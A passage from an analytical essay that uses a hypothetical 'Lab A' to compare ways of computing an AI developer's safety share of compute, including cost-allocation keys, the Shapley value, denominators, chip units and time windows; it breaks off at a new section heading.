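The percentages differ because safety examples tend to be short. A refusal might take a few sentences, while a mathematics or programming example often includes a reasoning trace, the long working a model writes before its answer. Suppose 15 safety examples average 600 tokens and 85 other examples average 2,000. The safety examples then contain 9,000 of 179,000 tokens, or 5%. Lab A's two assumptions are consistent if its other examples are about 3.4 times as long as its safety examples. If they were ten times as long, safety would have under 2% of the tokens. Since chips process every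 token, the token share is usually closer than the example share to the share of chip time.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its open models, so they can be compared. Tülu 3 (2024) was trained on about 939,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers. About 111,000 of them, or 12%, came from three datasets built to teach a model to resist manipulation and decline requests it shouldn't fulfil. For the smaller reasoning version of OLMo 3 (2025), the same three sources supplied about 90,000 of 2.27 million examples, or 4%. The number of safety examples fell by about a fifth, but the share fell mostly because the institute added a large amount of mathematics and code.

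Lab A's 15% is higher than the share for either Tülu 3 or OLMo 3. If the other examples in these mixtures were 3.4 times as long as the safety examples, as they are in Lab A's, safety would have 3.8% of the tokens for Tülu 3 and 1.2% for OLMo 3. The real ratio could be smaller for a reasoning model, because a developer can also train it to think at length about whether to refuse, which makes the safety examples longer.

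Fine-tuning is also only part of post-training. Tülu 3's reinforcement-learning stage trained the model on mathematics and following precise instructions, with no separate safety tasks, so safety's share of post-training as a whole was lower than its share of the fine-tuning examples. A commercial developer with millions of users has more reason to include safety tasks in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic does. The open models may therefore be a poor guide to how much safety training a company like Lab A would do.

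### Staff, and what outsiders can't check

The last assumption is that 20% of Lab A's research staff work on safety. They use 7 units of safety-only compute, while the other 80% use 67 units of capability-only compute. Leaving joint runs aside, a capability researcher uses about 2.4 times as much compute as a safety researcher. That fits Anthropic's remark that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, but it doesn't show that 20% is typical. Headcount also has an allocation problem, because the safety share depends on who counts as a safety researcher. If 50 of Lab A's 200 safety researchers worked on reward models, a definition that excluded that work would reduce the safety staff to 15% of its 1,000 researchers.

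Outsiders can check only Lab A's larger totals against public evidence (the final run, the rest of R&D, and the compute outside R&D). They can't check how the 80 units of R&D outside the final run divide into evaluations, capability experiments, dual-purpose research and safety research. The closest published figure is Anthropic's 6% for safety research. Lab A's 4 units of dedicated safety research are below that, but adding its 3 units of safety evaluations brings the total to 7. It's unclear whether Anthropic counted its evaluations, so either comparison could be the right one.

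The 6 units of dual-purpose research are the hardest to verify, because even an auditor with complete records would have to ask the researchers what each run was for. The safeguard classifiers are easier for an auditor to verify, because they are separate programs with their own compute, but outsiders can't see how often they run or how large they are. Lab A's classifiers use about 5% as much compute as the models they check. OpenAI's figure for its internal monitoring is 20%, although that system does a different job.

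The example portfolio still allows a fair comparison of allocation keys. The runs are the same under every key, so any difference in Lab A's safety share comes entirely from the keys. Anyone with better numbers for a real developer can put them in the table and recalculate the shares. The shares calculated for Lab A aren't estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else, because nobody outside those companies knows how large their joint runs are.

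## What share does each allocation key give for the same portfolio?

Lab A uses 100 units of R&D compute, so each unit that counts as safety adds one percentage point to its safety share. Safety-only runs take 7 units and capability-only runs take 67. The remaining 26 are joint, with 12 in final pretraining, 8 in post-training and 6 in dual-purpose research. Apart from one very narrow key, which leaves out some of the safety-only runs, every key starts from the same 7 units and adds some part of the 26, from none of it to all of it:

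**Safety share (%) = 7 + joint units counted as safety**

### Counting only safety-only runs

The narrowest key counts only dedicated safety research. Lab A's alignment and interpretability research uses 4 of its 100 units, so the share is 4.0%.

A company can take this number straight from its safety teams' compute budgets, without deciding what pretraining is for. The number is also hard to inflate, because calling ordinary product work "safety" doesn't raise it unless the company moves that work into the safety teams.

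The figure's weakness is that it omits the 3 units of safety evaluations, even though Lab A runs them only for safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, methods for making models helpful and harmless, and work on checking whether models really are aligned. Evaluating models for bad behavior belongs to the third category, which is as much a part of alignment research as the second.

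A developer could fairly count only inventing tests as research and treat running the same tests on every new model as quality control, like a carmaker's crash tests. But it should say that it has left those runs out, because evaluation can use a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its open models, puts evaluation at 10% to 20% of the compute budget during development of the recipe for its smaller reasoning model. Most of those tests measured capability, but long reasoning traces make safety tests use a lot of compute too.

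Counting all traceable safety compute includes the evaluations again, so the share is (4 + 3) ÷ 100, or 7.0%. Anthropic treated joint work the same way in its 6% estimate.

This percentage is the share of compute Lab A would save by stopping all its safety work. It would still do its capability-only runs, and presumably the joint runs too, because it needs them for its products. Those runs use 67 + 26 = 93 units, so stopping would save 7. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) calls this kind of saving an incremental cost. Under a test it describes, everyone who shares a cost should pay at least what they add to it, since otherwise the others are subsidizing them. Counting only dedicated research fails this test, because safety adds 7 units and that key assigns it only 4.

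Economists have another reason to count only the 7 units. In a chapter of Young's book, Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg quote the economist George Stigler, who thought it irrational for a firm to let any division of common costs affect how much it produces. By that reasoning, an executive deciding whether safety work is worth its compute should consider only the 7 units, because Lab A will use the other 26 either way.

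The true saving might be slightly more than 7 units. Without safety work, Lab A could drop the safety material from post-training, which is 5% of the tokens there, or about 0.4 units. A more serious problem is that safety work inside a joint run is not counted. If Lab A moved 2 units of compute from safety-only experiments to more safety training within post-training, its share would fall from 7.0% to 5.0%, even if the models came out safer.

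### Labels, training data and staff numbers

Developers who want to count some of their joint work as safety can use their own records to decide how much. The simplest way is to give each run one label for its primary purpose. Lab A does final pretraining and post-training mainly to build a better product, so both count as capability. The team that does the dual-purpose research labels it safety, so all 6 units count as safety. Safety compute is then 7 + 6 = 13 units, or 13.0% of the total.

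Giving each run one label is easy, even across thousands of jobs, and companies already organize their work by project and team. Labeling runs by purpose also shows why the company used the compute, which is arguably what people want to know when they ask about its priorities.

But the result depends heavily on who does the labeling. If Lab A's management overruled the team and labeled the dual-purpose research as capability work, the share would drop from 13.0% to 7.0%. If a manager instead labeled post-training as safety work because it is mainly about making models behave well, the share would rise to 21.0%.

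Reasonable people disagree about such labels. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF made chatbots much more useful, and Anthropic notes that the AI safety community often debates whether developing it "really" was safety research. Anthropic thinks it was, partly because later safety methods would have been impossible without it. That may be right, but the same argument would count a great deal of other work as safety research, since most safety methods build on something that also makes models more useful.

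Under a primary-purpose key, two developers could also label very similar preference-tuning runs differently, one as safety and the other as capability. In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Olmo 3*, earlier developers used it mainly to align models with human values, while the Olmo team used it to improve skills such as mathematics and coding.

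Companies could limit the problem by fixing each label before the run starts, based on the result the researchers hope for. A reward-model project meant to reduce dishonest answers would then count as safety even if it mostly improved coding. This prevents relabeling after the fact, but it gives researchers a reason to write proposals that will get the safety label.

Allocating a training run by its data can count part of the run as safety, instead of all or none. In Lab A's post-training, 15% of the examples are safety material, so 1.2 of the 8 units count as safety. None of pretraining counts, because Lab A adds no safety material to it. Dual-purpose research has no single dataset, so half of its 6 units count. The share is 7 + 1.2 + 3 = 11.2 units, or 11.2%. Counting tokens instead of examples lowers the post-training part to 5% of 8 units, or 0.4, and the share to 10.4%.

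The token version seems to me a better measure of compute because it tracks chip time more closely. It also matches a plausible estimate of the compute that safety work adds, since Lab A would save exactly 10.4 units if it stopped that work, dropped the safety tokens from post-training and did half as much dual-purpose research.

The training-data key depends more on the assumption about dual-purpose research than on the training data. That assumption accounts for 3 of the 4.2 joint units when Lab A counts examples, and 3 of the 3.4 when it counts tokens. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on an earlier family of models, safety prompts were 15% of the preference-tuning data, the same as Lab A's share of examples. Replacing that 15% with the 4% from the Olmo fine-tuning data would lower Lab A's safety compute share only from 11.2% to 10.3%.

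A harder problem is that training data in one category also affects a model's performance in others. The smaller Tulu 3 model scored 93.1 on safety tests after fine-tuning but 87.2 after preference tuning, even though 15% of the preference-tuning prompts were about safety. Conversely, when the Olmo team added safety examples to a small training mix, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it answers in ordinary conversation, rose from 19 to 33. The rest of the mix was reasoning problems, so the polite refusals may have helped simply by giving the model practice at conversation.

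A developer can reply that a compute share measures the resources used in training, not the results. The safety prompts may also have kept the Tulu score from falling further. The reply is reasonable as long as nobody reads 11.2% as the part of training that made the model safe.

Counting pretraining as zero is also open to dispute. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that language models learn a lot about human values during pretraining, and that methods for supervising models can build on this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that robust alignment has to begin in pretraining. The researchers generated reflections to accompany the web text in the training data, so that the model would start developing good values from the first token. They found benefits at two model sizes but haven't yet tested the method at larger scale.

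If Lab A adopted this method and the reflections made up 5% of its pretraining tokens, another 0.6 units would count as safety, and the token-based share would rise to 11.0%. For a developer that adds no such text, counting none of its pretraining as safety is defensible. The alternative is to search ordinary web text for passages about honesty or kindness and count those, and it's hard to see what would limit that count.

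Safety researchers make up 20% of Lab A's research staff, so the headcount key counts 20% of the joint compute as safety. That is 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 units, and the safety share is 12.2%. The lab already keeps a staff list for other reasons, so nobody has to inspect the runs, and an auditor can check the list without understanding machine learning. Headcount also roughly shows how the company divides its attention, which for some purposes may matter more than how it divides its chips.

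Under a headcount key, hiring can change the safety share even though it doesn't change what a training run does. Suppose Lab A, which has 200 safety researchers among its 1,000 research staff, hired 100 more to read transcripts. Safety staff would then be 300 of 1,100, or 27%, and the safety share would rise to 14.1% without any additional compute for safety. Reclassifying staff can also change the share. If the lab stopped counting reward-model work as safety and this cut safety staff to 15% of the total, the share would fall to 10.9%.

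Counting only the people who work on each joint run would be an improvement. If 10 of the 100 people on the post-training team worked on safety, 10% of post-training compute would count as safety, regardless of staffing elsewhere in the company. Headcount would still be only loosely related to compute, since one engineer can start a job that occupies thousands of chips.

### Proportional and equal splits

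A developer with no useful records about its joint runs can still divide their compute by formula, for example in proportion to traceable compute. Safety has 7 of Lab A's 74 traceable units, so it gets 7/74 of the 26 joint units, or about 2.46. This brings safety's total to 9.46 of Lab A's 100 units, or 9.5%.

This equals safety's share of the traceable compute alone (7 ÷ 74, or 9.5%), so the size of Lab A's joint runs doesn't affect the result.

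Rules of this kind are common in business because they are easy to apply and need no new data. Biddle and Steinberg describe a 1968 survey in which 306 of 346 companies divided common costs, such as research and advertising, among their divisions. Some did so by each division's sales or assets. An AI developer could justify such a rule on the grounds that its single-purpose runs show how it divides compute when it has a free choice, and so give a reasonable guess about the rest.

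The formula may give a poor estimate. Lab A's capability experiments use 64 units because testing ideas for bigger models takes a lot of compute, which is little evidence of how much pretraining contributes to safety. The formula also exaggerates changes. Moving one unit from capability-only to safety-only runs raises the share by 1.35 percentage points, because the formula then also counts a larger part of the joint runs as safety.

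Splitting the joint runs equally gives safety 13 of the 26 units. Safety's total is then 7 + 13 = 20 units, a share of 20.0%. An equal split seems fair when both purposes need a run and nobody can show that one needs it more. Once the developer has decided which runs are joint, it has nothing left to estimate, so it has less room to adjust the share.

However, an equal split depends on how many purposes there are. Young gives the example of a mathematician who gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago on a single trip. The hosts could divide the fare equally among three cities or six lectures, and the travel costs don't determine which is right.

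Lab A has the same choice. If it counts safety, coding and scientific reasoning as the purposes of its joint runs, safety gets a third of the 26 units and the share is 15.7%. If it divides safety into preventing misuse and preventing deception, and leaves capability as one purpose, safety gets two-thirds and the share is 24.3%. The developer can argue that a safety share compares safety with capability, so there are two purposes by definition. That's good enough for a published percentage, but safety then gets half of the joint compute because the comparison was phrased in terms of two purposes.

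An equal split also does not show how much compute the company would free by ending safety work. An executive who relied on the 20.0% share might expect to free 20 units, but would free only 7. *An Application of Game Theory* argues that errors in cost allocation do harm because managers act on the numbers. It describes accountants who admit that their allocations are partly arbitrary but consider the errors harmless, since they only move profit from one part of the company to another. But a division that pays too much for an internal service may buy it from an outside supplier, which can look like a saving for the division while the company loses money.

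### The Shapley value

Unlike an equal split, the Shapley value takes account of how much each purpose would need by itself. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together and how they might share the results. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central concept of the field. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The economist Martin Shubik had the idea of using it for accounts. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), he recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could treat Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions.

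The procedure for shared costs treats the purposes as if they joined a project one at a time, and assigns each one the increase in cost when it joins. Because that increase depends on the order, each purpose's share is its average increase over all possible orders.

Lab A has two purposes, which can join in two orders. Suppose first that Lab A would still need every joint run in full if it did only safety work. If safety joins first, it needs its own 7 units and all 26 joint units, or 33 in total, and capability then adds its own 67. If capability joins first, it needs 67 + 26 = 93 units, and safety adds 7.

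| Order | Added by safety | Added by capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Capability first | 7 | 93 | 100 |
| **Average** | **20** | **80** | **100** |

The safety share is ½ × (33 + 7) = 20.0%. This equals the equal-split share because whichever purpose comes first is assigned all the joint runs, and each comes first half the time.

The assumption that safety alone would need every joint run is generous, because a developer interested only in safety might use a smaller model and a shorter post-training run. Suppose it would need half the pretraining (6 units), half the post-training (4) and all the dual-purpose research (6). Safety would then need 7 + 16 = 23 units by itself, and its share would be ½ × (23 + 7) = 15.0%, leaving 85.0% for capability.

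With more than two purposes, the calculation works the same way but with more orders. Young gives figures for dams built by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency, to serve navigation, flood control and electric power. Navigation comes first in two of the six possible orders, and a project for navigation alone would have cost $163.5 million. It comes last in two others, where adding it to a project that already served the other two purposes would have cost $45.2 million. In the remaining two it comes second, adding $160.8 million after flood control or $128.7 million after power. The average over all six orders is $117.8 million, out of a total of $412.6 million.

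The main attraction of the Shapley value is that it follows from a few principles most people would accept before seeing the result. The charges have to add up to the total cost. Two participants with identical effects on costs should pay the same, and one that adds no cost should pay nothing. Dividing the costs category by category should give the same answer as dividing them all at once. Young presents Shapley's proof that no other method satisfies all of these principles.

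The last principle is convenient because Lab A can treat each run separately. Under the assumption that produces the 15.0% share, safety gets 3 of the 12 pretraining units, 2 of the 8 post-training units and 3 of the 6 dual-purpose units, plus its own 7. If Lab A later gets a better estimate for post-training, it can revise that part without changing the rest.

Game theory has produced several competing methods, and they disagree when there are many participants. Water agencies, for example, often charge each participant the cost it adds to the project, then divide the remaining cost in proportion to what each saves by joining. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compares this approach with proportional rules and the Shapley value. In Young's figures for a water system in southern Sweden, one group of towns would pay 3.9 million crowns under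 one method and 6.6 million under another.

When only two purposes share the compute, the methods largely agree. The water agencies' method, the Shapley value and a third method called the nucleolus all give safety the midpoint between the least and the most it could fairly be allocated. The least is the 7 units it adds to the total, and the most is what it would need alone. The midpoint is 20 units if safety would need 33 alone, and 15 if it would need 23.

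So the result depends more on the estimate of what safety would need alone than on the choice of method, and that estimate is a guess because no developer has run Lab A's safety program without its capability program. Engineers can at least price a smaller dam from drawings, but even they rely on ad hoc assumptions, according to a chapter on Japanese reservoirs in Young's book. In AI research, two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether interpretability work needs a full-sized model or one a tenth of the size.

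Averaging halves the effect of an error in the stand-alone estimate, so an error of 10 units changes the safety share by only 5 percentage points. The other number in the average, the compute safety adds when it joins second, is also uncertain. If capability alone would need only 95% of the post-training and half of the dual-purpose research, safety would add 10.4 units instead of 7. With a stand-alone requirement of 33 units, safety's share would then be 21.7%.

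### Stand-alone compute

The share is highest when it counts all the compute that safety work would need if nobody at Lab A cared about capability. If that includes all the joint runs, the stand-alone compute for safety is 7 + 26 = 33 units, and the share is 33.0%.

The rationale is that safety research needs frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available at the time. Anthropic gave this as a major reason for the company's existence. Its statement starts from the view that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. It then gives more specific reasons:

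- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such a system would have little to study.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge which answer is right. Models that can't argue well are no use for testing it.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow, because they mostly worry about future models.
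- If very large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic argued that it had to develop models itself because safety research needs more than the API access that customers have. Interpretability researchers have to look inside a model, and others have to retrain it. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work written from inside Anthropic, likewise says that the work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and it mentions a botched pretraining run as one threat to that access.

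If this is right, counting pretraining only as capability compute is misleading. An interpretability team that spends a month examining a frontier model might use very little compute itself, but it couldn't do that work without the 12 units spent on pretraining the model.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it justifies building the models the company sells. The statement acknowledges this tension and says the company must avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also describes safety work that deliberately uses small models. For example, the company planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do serious harm. At least some of Lab A's safety research could therefore go ahead without its largest training runs.

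A safety team that needs a frontier model also doesn't necessarily have to train one. The Allen Institute built its Tulu 3 models on Llama 3, which Meta had pretrained and released. Anyone with a copy of such a model can look inside it and retrain it, which covers the kinds of access that Anthropic says an API can't provide. If Lab A's safety team started from such a model, it would need no pretraining. Its stand-alone compute would be 7 + 8 + 6 = 21 units, and the Shapley value would fall to 14.0%. This wouldn't help with problems that appear only in the most capable models, unless one of those was available for download.

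The 33 units may also be too few, because developing a frontier model takes research into how to train it as well as a final training run. *The Checklist* says that safety work could also suffer if Anthropic missed out on smaller improvements to its methods, and at Lab A, such improvements come from the 64 units of capability experiments. If safety work requires the model, and the model requires the experiments, then safety alone would require 33 + 64 = 97 units, leaving out only the capability evaluations. But a 97% safety share is an absurd description of the priorities of a company that does mostly capability research. A developer could argue that a safety-only lab would copy published methods instead of running the experiments, but such a lab could also copy a published model. A developer that stops at 33 units therefore needs a reason to include the final run but not the research behind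 it.

As in the miniature example, the shares for the two purposes add up to more than 100%. Capability alone would need 67 + 26 = 93 units, so the total is 33% + 93% = 126%. Similarly, separate Tennessee Valley dam projects for navigation, flood control and power would have cost $554.4 million in all, 34% more than the combined project. This is normal, since people share projects because doing everything separately takes more resources.

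A developer therefore can't use stand-alone compute to divide its total between safety and capability. The 33% is just the share of the lab's compute that a safety-only program would need.

Scaling the two shares down would make them add up to 100%. The accounting researcher Shane Moriarity proposed a rule of this kind in 1975, which charged each division its stand-alone cost minus a part of the joint savings proportional to that cost. Under this rule, safety's share at Lab A would be 33 ÷ 126, or 26.2%, and capability's would be 73.8%. However, the scaled share no longer shows how much compute safety would need by itself, which was the reason for using stand-alone compute.

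### The results for Lab A

Cost-allocation theory rules out few of these results. Young combines two requirements, that participants pay at least the cost they add and that they pay no more than they would alone. For Lab A, these allow a safety share from 7% to 33%, or from 7% to 23% if a safety-only developer could manage with half the pretraining and post-training. Only the 4.0% result falls outside both ranges. Young concludes that there is "no all-embracing solution" to cost allocation and that the best method depends on the context.

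| Allocation key | Joint units counted as safety | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research only | 0 | 4 | 4.0% |
| All traceable safety compute | 0 | 4 + 3 | 7.0% |
| Joint runs in proportion to traceable compute | 2.5 | 7 + 26 × 7/74 | 9.5% |
| Training data, by tokens | 3.4 | 7 + 5% of 8 + half of 6 | 10.4% |
| Training data, by examples | 4.2 | 7 + 15% of 8 + half of 6 | 11.2% |
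| Headcount | 5.2 | 7 + 20% of 26 | 12.2% |
| Primary purpose, with dual-purpose research labeled safety | 6 | 7 + 6 | 13.0% |
| Shapley value, if safety alone would need 16 joint units | 8 | ½ × (23 + 7) | 15.0% |
| Shapley value, if safety alone would need all 26 joint units | 13 | ½ × (33 + 7) | 20.0% |
| Joint runs split equally | 13 | 7 + half of 26 | 20.0% |
| Stand-alone compute | 26 | 7 + 26 | 33.0% |

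## How much do the denominator, the unit and the time window change the figure?

Lab A's dedicated safety research uses 4 units of compute, none of them in joint runs, so the method of dividing joint runs can't affect that amount. Lab A could still truthfully report it as 2%, 4% or 11% of its compute. The keys in the table of results all changed the numerator. This section keeps the treatment of joint runs fixed and varies the denominator, the unit and the time window.

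### The denominator

Four units are 4.0% of Lab A's 100 units of R&D compute and 2.0% of its 200 total units. Using the larger denominator halves every share in the table of results, so the range from 4% to 33% becomes 2% to 16.5%.

Safety's share of R&D compute shows how a company divides its research, while its share of all compute also depends on how much customers use the company's products. If customers used Lab A's models 50% more, and compute outside R&D rose from 100 units to 150, dedicated safety research would fall from 2% of all compute (4 ÷ 200) to 1.6% (4 ÷ 250), even though it still used 4 units.

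Once the total includes customer compute, it makes sense to count the safeguard classifiers too. Lab A's traceable safety compute and its classifiers come to 7 + 5 = 12 units, or 6.0% of all compute, down from 7% of R&D compute. Because Lab A splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers, the 6.0% is the average of the safety shares on the two sides, 7% and 5%. If the lab counted only dedicated research on the R&D side, adding the classifiers and customer compute would instead raise its share from 4.0% of R&D compute to (4 + 5) ÷ 200, or 4.5% of all compute.

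Lab A's 6% is a share of all its compute, while the 6% that Anthropic reported for itself is a share of R&D compute. At Lab A's size, 6% of all compute is 12 units and 6% of R&D compute is 6 units. Nearly half of the 12 units go to screening customer traffic, which a reader who cares about alignment research may not want to count.

A developer could also use a smaller denominator than total R&D compute. Suppose Lab A reports only on the release program, which consists of the final pretraining run, post-training and the evaluations. These add up to 26 units, coincidentally the same as the joint runs. If 15% of post-training counts as safety, as under the key that counts training examples, the numerator is 3 units of safety evaluations plus 1.2 units of post-training. The share is 4.2 ÷ 26, or 16.2%.

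| Numerator | Units | Share of release program (26) | Share of R&D (100) | Share of all compute (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | 4 | Outside the program | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Safety evaluations and 15% of post-training | 4.2 | 16.2% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Traceable safety compute | 7 | Partly outside | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Traceable safety compute and classifiers | 12 | Partly outside | Partly outside | 6.0% |

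Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model might reasonably prefer the release program as the denominator, since it covers the work on that model and excludes research for later ones. But the percentage is high mainly because the 74 excluded units include all 64 units of capability experiments. For a developer whose final runs took 10 units instead of 20, with the same evaluations and mix of training, the percentage would rise to 3.6 ÷ 16, or 22.5%.

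It is also not always clear what counts as R&D. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical disclosure in which 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D, and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers while producing material that the company later trains on, and they count this 2% toward capabilities. If Lab A moved a similar share of its customer compute, about 9 units, into R&D, dedicated safety research would fall from 4.0% to 3.7%.

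The total can also depend on who pays the cloud provider. Epoch AI's total includes the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it, but not the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks such choices may change its estimates by 10% to 25%. If Lab A's partners used another 50 units to run its models, including them would cut safety's share of all compute from 2.0% to 1.6%.

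Including idle capacity in the total lowers every share by the same proportion. Dean and Larsen define idle capacity as compute that is switched off or not in use, such as spare chips, failed machines and new racks that haven't started work, and they put it at 7% in their example. Lab A's 200 units are all in use. If it had another 15 idle units, or 7% of its fleet, the total would be 215 units, and the shares of 2.0% and 6.0% would fall to 1.9% and 5.6%.

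### The unit

So far all of Lab A's compute has been in H100-equivalents. To calculate them, Epoch AI compares the peak number of 8-bit operations that each chip can perform. These are calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which are imprecise but fast. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion of them a second, so

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)**

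Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, counts as a little under a third, so the 226,324 A100s in Epoch AI's sales data count as 71,362 H100-equivalents.

Suppose Lab A's safety researchers do their dedicated research on older chips with a third of an H100's throughput, while everyone else uses H100s. Their 4 units of compute then take 12 units of raw GPU-hours, while the other 96 units of R&D still take 96. Safety's share of raw GPU-hours is therefore 12 of 108, or 11.1%, almost three times the 4% share measured in H100-equivalent hours.

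Measuring by spending changes the safety share again. If the older chips cost half as much per H100-equivalent, safety accounts for 2 of 98 units of spending, or 2.0%.

That discount may be too generous for rented chips. In October, an A100 cost $1.35 to $1.38 an hour and an H100 cost $2.73 on the cloud company Massed Compute's marketplace, according to *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The A100 was half the price but had a third of the computing power, so each H100-equivalent cost about one and a half times as much on A100s as on H100s. At those prices, safety would account for 5.9% of spending. Large developers don't pay one vendor's list prices, though, and a company that owns old chips may treat them as nearly free. Epoch AI also assumes that Anthropic has paid less per H100-equivalent than the usual rental price, partly because Google's and Amazon's own chips are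 cheaper.

The share can also be measured in electricity. Epoch AI puts server power at 812.5 watts per A100 and 1,275 watts per H100. If Lab A's older chips are A100s, safety research draws 7.4% of the power. The table sets the H100's power and price at 1.

| Unit | Dedicated safety research | All other R&D | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPU-hours | 12 | 96 | 11.1% |
| Server power | 7.65 | 96 | 7.4% |
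| Spending, at the marketplace's prices | 6 | 96 | 5.9% |
| H100-equivalents | 4 | 96 | 4.0% |
| Spending, at half price per H100-equivalent | 2 | 96 | 2.0% |

H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak arithmetic, so they distinguish fast chips from slow ones, which raw GPU-hours don't, and they don't depend on contracts, as prices do. But many jobs are limited by something other than arithmetic. A model writing an answer has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, so a chip with faster memory can produce more text even if it does arithmetic no faster. For example, the think tank IFP explains that the H200 has the same logic die (the part that does the calculating) as the H100 but more and better memory, so it runs finished models better. Epoch AI's conversion counts each H200 as one H100.

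Counting operations alone can greatly understate the capacity of newer chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' summary of it, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 but has about 25 times the capacity on agentic work, where a model carries out a long task using tools. Wiring also matters, since the GB300 connected in groups of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of a version with the same generation of silicon connected in groups of eight.

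In a benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an H200 ran 1.4, a ratio of about 41. Nvidia published that result about its own chips, so it deserves some caution. The ratio also depends on the task and on how quickly each agent has to get its answers, so it isn't a direct check on Li's 25.

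Suppose Lab A runs its dedicated safety research on H100s and all its other R&D on GB300s. For every 4 H100s used for safety, the other R&D uses 38.4 GB300s, which count as 96 H100-equivalents. Safety then has 9.4% of the chips but 4.0% of the H100-equivalents. If Lab A converted the GB300s at the agentic rate instead, they would count as 960 H100-equivalents and the safety share would be 0.4%.

That last conversion suits pretraining poorly, because pretraining makes much better use of a chip's arithmetic. But R&D also includes evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and for these the ordinary H100-equivalent may badly understate what a new chip can do. No single ratio is right for all of these workloads. The peak 8-bit ratio is probably still the best default for a published share, because anyone can look it up and it doesn't change from job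 to job, though it measures how much capacity a team occupied, not how much work the team got done.

The choice of unit also affects trends. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. A safety team whose H100-equivalents tripled would have outpaced the growth in 8-bit compute, but it would have fallen behind the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity if its chips were no better suited to agentic work than before.

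### The time window

Some differences that seem to come from the choice of unit come partly from the dates measured. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet had about 75% as much electrical capacity at the end of the year. Cheaper chips may explain some of this gap. Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year, leaving little time for it to add to 2025 spending.

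The timing of a developer's R&D can have a similar effect on its safety share. Suppose Lab A does all its final pretraining in 10 weeks, on capacity borrowed from serving customers, and spreads the rest of its R&D evenly over the year. Dedicated safety research then uses 4 ÷ 52, or 0.077 units, every week. All R&D except final pretraining, including safety, uses 88 ÷ 52, or 1.69 units, a week, and pretraining adds 1.2 units in each of its 10 weeks.

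| Period | Dedicated safety research | R&D compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week with final pretraining | 0.077 | 2.89 | 2.7% |
| Any other week | 0.077 | 1.69 | 4.5% |
| The whole year | 4 | 100 | 4.0% |

Lab A's safety team does the same work every week, but no single week's percentage matches the annual figure of 4.0%. Lab A gets that figure by dividing the year's safety compute by the year's total compute. Averaging the 52 weekly percentages gives 4.2% instead, because it weights quiet weeks as heavily as busy ones.

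This makes a one-week snapshot such as Anthropic's 6% hard to extend to a year without knowing whether it came from an ordinary week or a pretraining week. For a developer with Lab A's calendar, 6% in an ordinary week would mean 5.3% for the year, while 6% in a pretraining week would mean 9.0%.

The figure also depends on where the borrowed capacity comes from. If it all comes from customers, Lab A's total stays the same and dedicated safety research is 2.0% of all compute every week, so this share is steadier than the share of R&D compute. But the compute left for customers and classifiers would drop by more than half during pretraining. Customers would notice, so a real developer might cut its other research instead. If Lab A kept its R&D compute constant and cut all R&D except pretraining proportionally, including safety, safety's share would fall to 1.7% in a pretraining week because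 the team would have less compute.

Evaluations can instead raise the figure. Suppose Lab A also runs its 3 units of safety evaluations in a separate 10-week period before a release, again on borrowed capacity. Traceable safety compute is then 19.5% of R&D in those weeks, 2.7% during pretraining, 4.7% in the remaining weeks and 7.0% over the year. A company that could choose its week after seeing the results could report a share well above its annual figure. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, each covering the whole period since the last one. This would remove that choice, although the percentages would still vary a lot between disclosures.

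When a company is growing quickly, a full-year figure also gives more weight to the later months, because more of the compute is used then. With steady growth at OpenAI's recent rate of about fourfold a year, two-thirds of a year's compute falls in its second half. If a safety team starts January with 8% of the chips and keeps the same chips all year, it has 2% by the end of December because the total has quadrupled. OpenAI's pledge shrinks in the same way as its stock of chips grows. The team's share of the compute used over the whole year is 3.7%.

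## Which choices move the figure most, and can they reverse a comparison?

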